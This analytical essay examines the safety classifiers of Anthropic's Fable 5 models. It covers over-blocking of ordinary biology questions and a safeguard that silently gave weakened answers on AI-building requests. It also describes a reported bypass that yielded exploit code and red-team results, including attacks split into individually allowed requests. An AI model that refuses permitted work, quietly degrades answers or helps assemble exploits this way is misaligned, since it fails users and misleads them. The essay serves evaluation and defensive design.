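| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
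| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many science subjects the tester included. The high-school biology result is much stronger because, even with only 15 questions, the true block rate for similar questions was probably above 80%. The test doesn't show that Fable blocked school biology more often than virology, since a gap of four questions could easily be due to chance. It also covers only one version of the classifier, at one time, in one of Anthropic's products.

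*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional evaluators had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% with the fallback model's answers included and 56% when refusals counted as failures. These tests contain far more science than ordinary use, so their results are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure and reflect how much the safeguards hinder scientists.

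The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For requests about building frontier AI models, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the safeguard the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question or using another model, and other users may start to doubt good answers. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback, which made each false positive less harmful without requiring a new threshold.

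### When a whole subject is in scope

Anthropic and its critics could agree on every fact about these blocks and still disagree about how many were false positives. Suppose the classifier sends 1,000 biology requests to the fallback model. Of these, 800 are about health or schoolwork, 199 are about research that could help either a drug developer or a weapon maker, and one is from somebody building a weapon.

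| What the policy means to block | False positives among the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Almost all biology | 0 |
| Dual-use research and weapons work | 800 |
| Weapons work only | 999 |

At launch, Anthropic said it had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. Under that policy, blocking the giraffe question was correct, but in August the company called such blocks false positives. The student loses the answer whether the block is counted as correct or as a false positive, so an operator can report a lower false positive rate by widening the policy, without helping anyone. Reporting how often each group of users is turned away avoids this problem.

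### Suspension and return

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit one.

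Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

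The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the miss rate for attackers who use others, and it doesn't show that the change prevented much harm. If a criminal could get the same help from an older model, blocking it on Fable achieves almost nothing and does not justify interrupting even a few programmers. The best safety argument for the new classifier is that a technique that works on a harmless case might later work on a dangerous one. Anthropic would have had to measure how often this occurs to know whether the extra false positives were worthwhile.

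### The August update changed the curve

In early August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

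A more lenient threshold on the same classifier could cut false positives this much, but it would let more harmful requests through. In the running example, reducing the strict threshold's 10,000 daily false positives by 85% would raise misses from 0.5 a day to about 1.9, if the ROC curve is straight between the strict and middle thresholds. That is worthwhile only if R is below 6,000. A better classifier, which raises the whole curve, could make the same cut without more misses, which would be worthwhile at any R.

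Anthropic redefined what its classifier should block by rewriting its "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as a loosening. That is true for harmless users, but a better classifier could give them more access without giving attackers more.

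To check whether it did, outsiders would need the miss rates before and after the change. Anthropic wrote only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure allows a partial check. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests and the new one flags 150 of them. If 100 of the original 1,000 were harmful or dual-use under the new rules, the new classifier could still be catching them all, but if 300 were, it must be missing at least 150. Anthropic could rule out the second possibility by publishing the share of previously flagged requests that its new rules would still block.

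### Fable 5.1 and later

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists 85% fewer biology interventions among the improvements. This is probably the August cut reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model's biological safeguards as the same as those used with Fable 5.

The cybersecurity changes were new, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Any user can now ask the model to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks the work more often helps attackers. Anthropic also chose a "wider safety margin" because the new model is better at hacking. False positives can fall despite a wider margin if the classifier has improved or the policy blocks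 less.

In June, the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to get much of what the new policy allows. Finding a flaw in source code, which counted as a minor failure of the safeguards at the time, is now permitted. An operator has to relabel the old test set to match the new policy before comparing miss rates across such a change. Otherwise, a classifier that correctly follows the policy will appear to have become worse.

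Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers all three versions, still calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and warns professional biologists not to rely on the models. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including biology requests. Anthropic says it chose these categories because they have the lowest false positive rates. But a harmless user who is blocked in one of them now loses money as well as an answer, so each false positive does more harm.

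### What Anthropic published about misses

Anthropic gave some evidence about harmless requests at every stage, and less about harmful ones.

| Change | Evidence on harmless requests | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Red-team results, but no overall miss rate |
| Return, July | More coding requests flagged, with no figure | Under 1% for one reported technique |
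| Biology update, August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No figure |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | Top marks on Anthropic's own cybersecurity test |

Nobody outside the company can calculate a break-even ratio for any of these changes. The September test is also of limited use for future revisions, because once a classifier catches essentially everything in a test set, the operator needs harder examples to tell whether the next version is better.

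Outside red-teamers tested Fable 5.1. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. By the rule of three, the true success rate on the harmful questions could be as high as 3%. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. The classifier had judged each request correctly under the policy, so a stricter threshold would help only by blocking a great deal of ordinary defensive work. Monitoring whole accounts is more likely to catch these attacks, though it would miss anything the attacker asks another company's model.

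Some evidence also suggests that the threat is real. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim to have stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons. But we can't tell from blocked attempts how many others succeeded.

### Whose costs drove each change

Three kinds of loss could have influenced Anthropic: physical harm from misuse, losses to users whose work it blocked, and its own regulatory and commercial losses. The company doesn't rank them, so any account of its motives is partly guesswork.

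The risk of physical harm best explains the broad biology classifier at launch. It hardly explains the July classifier, since Anthropic itself maintained that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. More likely, the company needed the government to lift its order. Relations were already bad. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had blacklisted Anthropic in March and the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

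In August and September, the interventions were starting to hurt Anthropic as well as its users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Investors also expected Anthropic to file for a public offering within weeks.

A developer's cost ratio can therefore differ from society's, and it can change even when the danger stays the same. The following illustration uses invented figures and the thresholds from the running example.

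| Whose costs | One miss | One false positive | R | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10,000 | $2 | 5,000 | Middle |
| Developer, with some liability and lost sales | $100 | $0.10 | 1,000 | Middle |
| Developer, with a risk of suspension | $2,100 | $0.10 | 21,000 | Strict |
| Developer, once customers start leaving | $2,100 | $1 | 2,100 | Middle |

The third row adds a one in 100,000 chance that a miss leads to a suspension costing the developer $200 million. This is enough to make the strict threshold best for the developer, although the middle one is still best for society. (The first row leaves out what users lose during a suspension, which would raise society's ratio somewhat.)

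Supporters of regulation can reply that developers need this kind of pressure because they would otherwise pay for only a small part of the damage from an attack. That is true when the penalty depends on the harm. But if a regulator reacts as strongly to a harmless demonstration as to an attack, developers have a reason to block whatever looks alarming, even if a less visible weakness is more dangerous. A severity scale like the one Anthropic proposed after the suspension could help, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

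### A procedure for revising a threshold

An operator can prepare for the next revision before it becomes urgent:

1. Choose the triggers in advance. These should include a severe bypass, a high block rate for any group of users, a change in prevalence, and a new main or fallback model. If Anthropic had set a 10% limit on blocked school biology questions, a test with 15 questions would have revealed the problem on the first day.

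2. Decide what to change. If the classifier ranks requests well but flags too many, a new threshold may be enough. If it can't tell a giraffe question from weapons research, it needs better training. If people disagree about what it should block, they need to rewrite the policy. If the complaint is about hidden interventions, the operator should change the response.

3. Measure both errors on the same requests. The operator runs the old and new versions side by side, and reviewers label the requests on which they disagree, since the others don't affect the comparison. In the running example, the 85% cut would release about 8,500 requests a day, so ten reviewers could read one day's worth in about nine days. They would expect to find only one or two harmful ones, so the operator also needs fresh red-team examples. If the policy has changed, reviewers should label everything under both the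 old and new versions.

4. Record the reasons. The record should give both error rates, the range of R that would justify the change, and whose costs the operator counted. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 has a dated changelog that describes the switch from hidden to visible interventions, which is a good start, but it gives no error rates for the change.

5. Set a review date. This matters most for restrictions introduced in a hurry. Anthropic promised in June to refine its new cybersecurity classifier but gave no date, and the 60% improvement came two months later. Letting an emergency restriction expire automatically would be reckless if a miss could kill thousands of people. A safer rule is to keep the restriction in place but require a named person to justify renewing it. The same review should check that the classifier is running everywhere it should be, to catch gaps like the one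 that The Next Web reported on Anthropic's contractor platforms.
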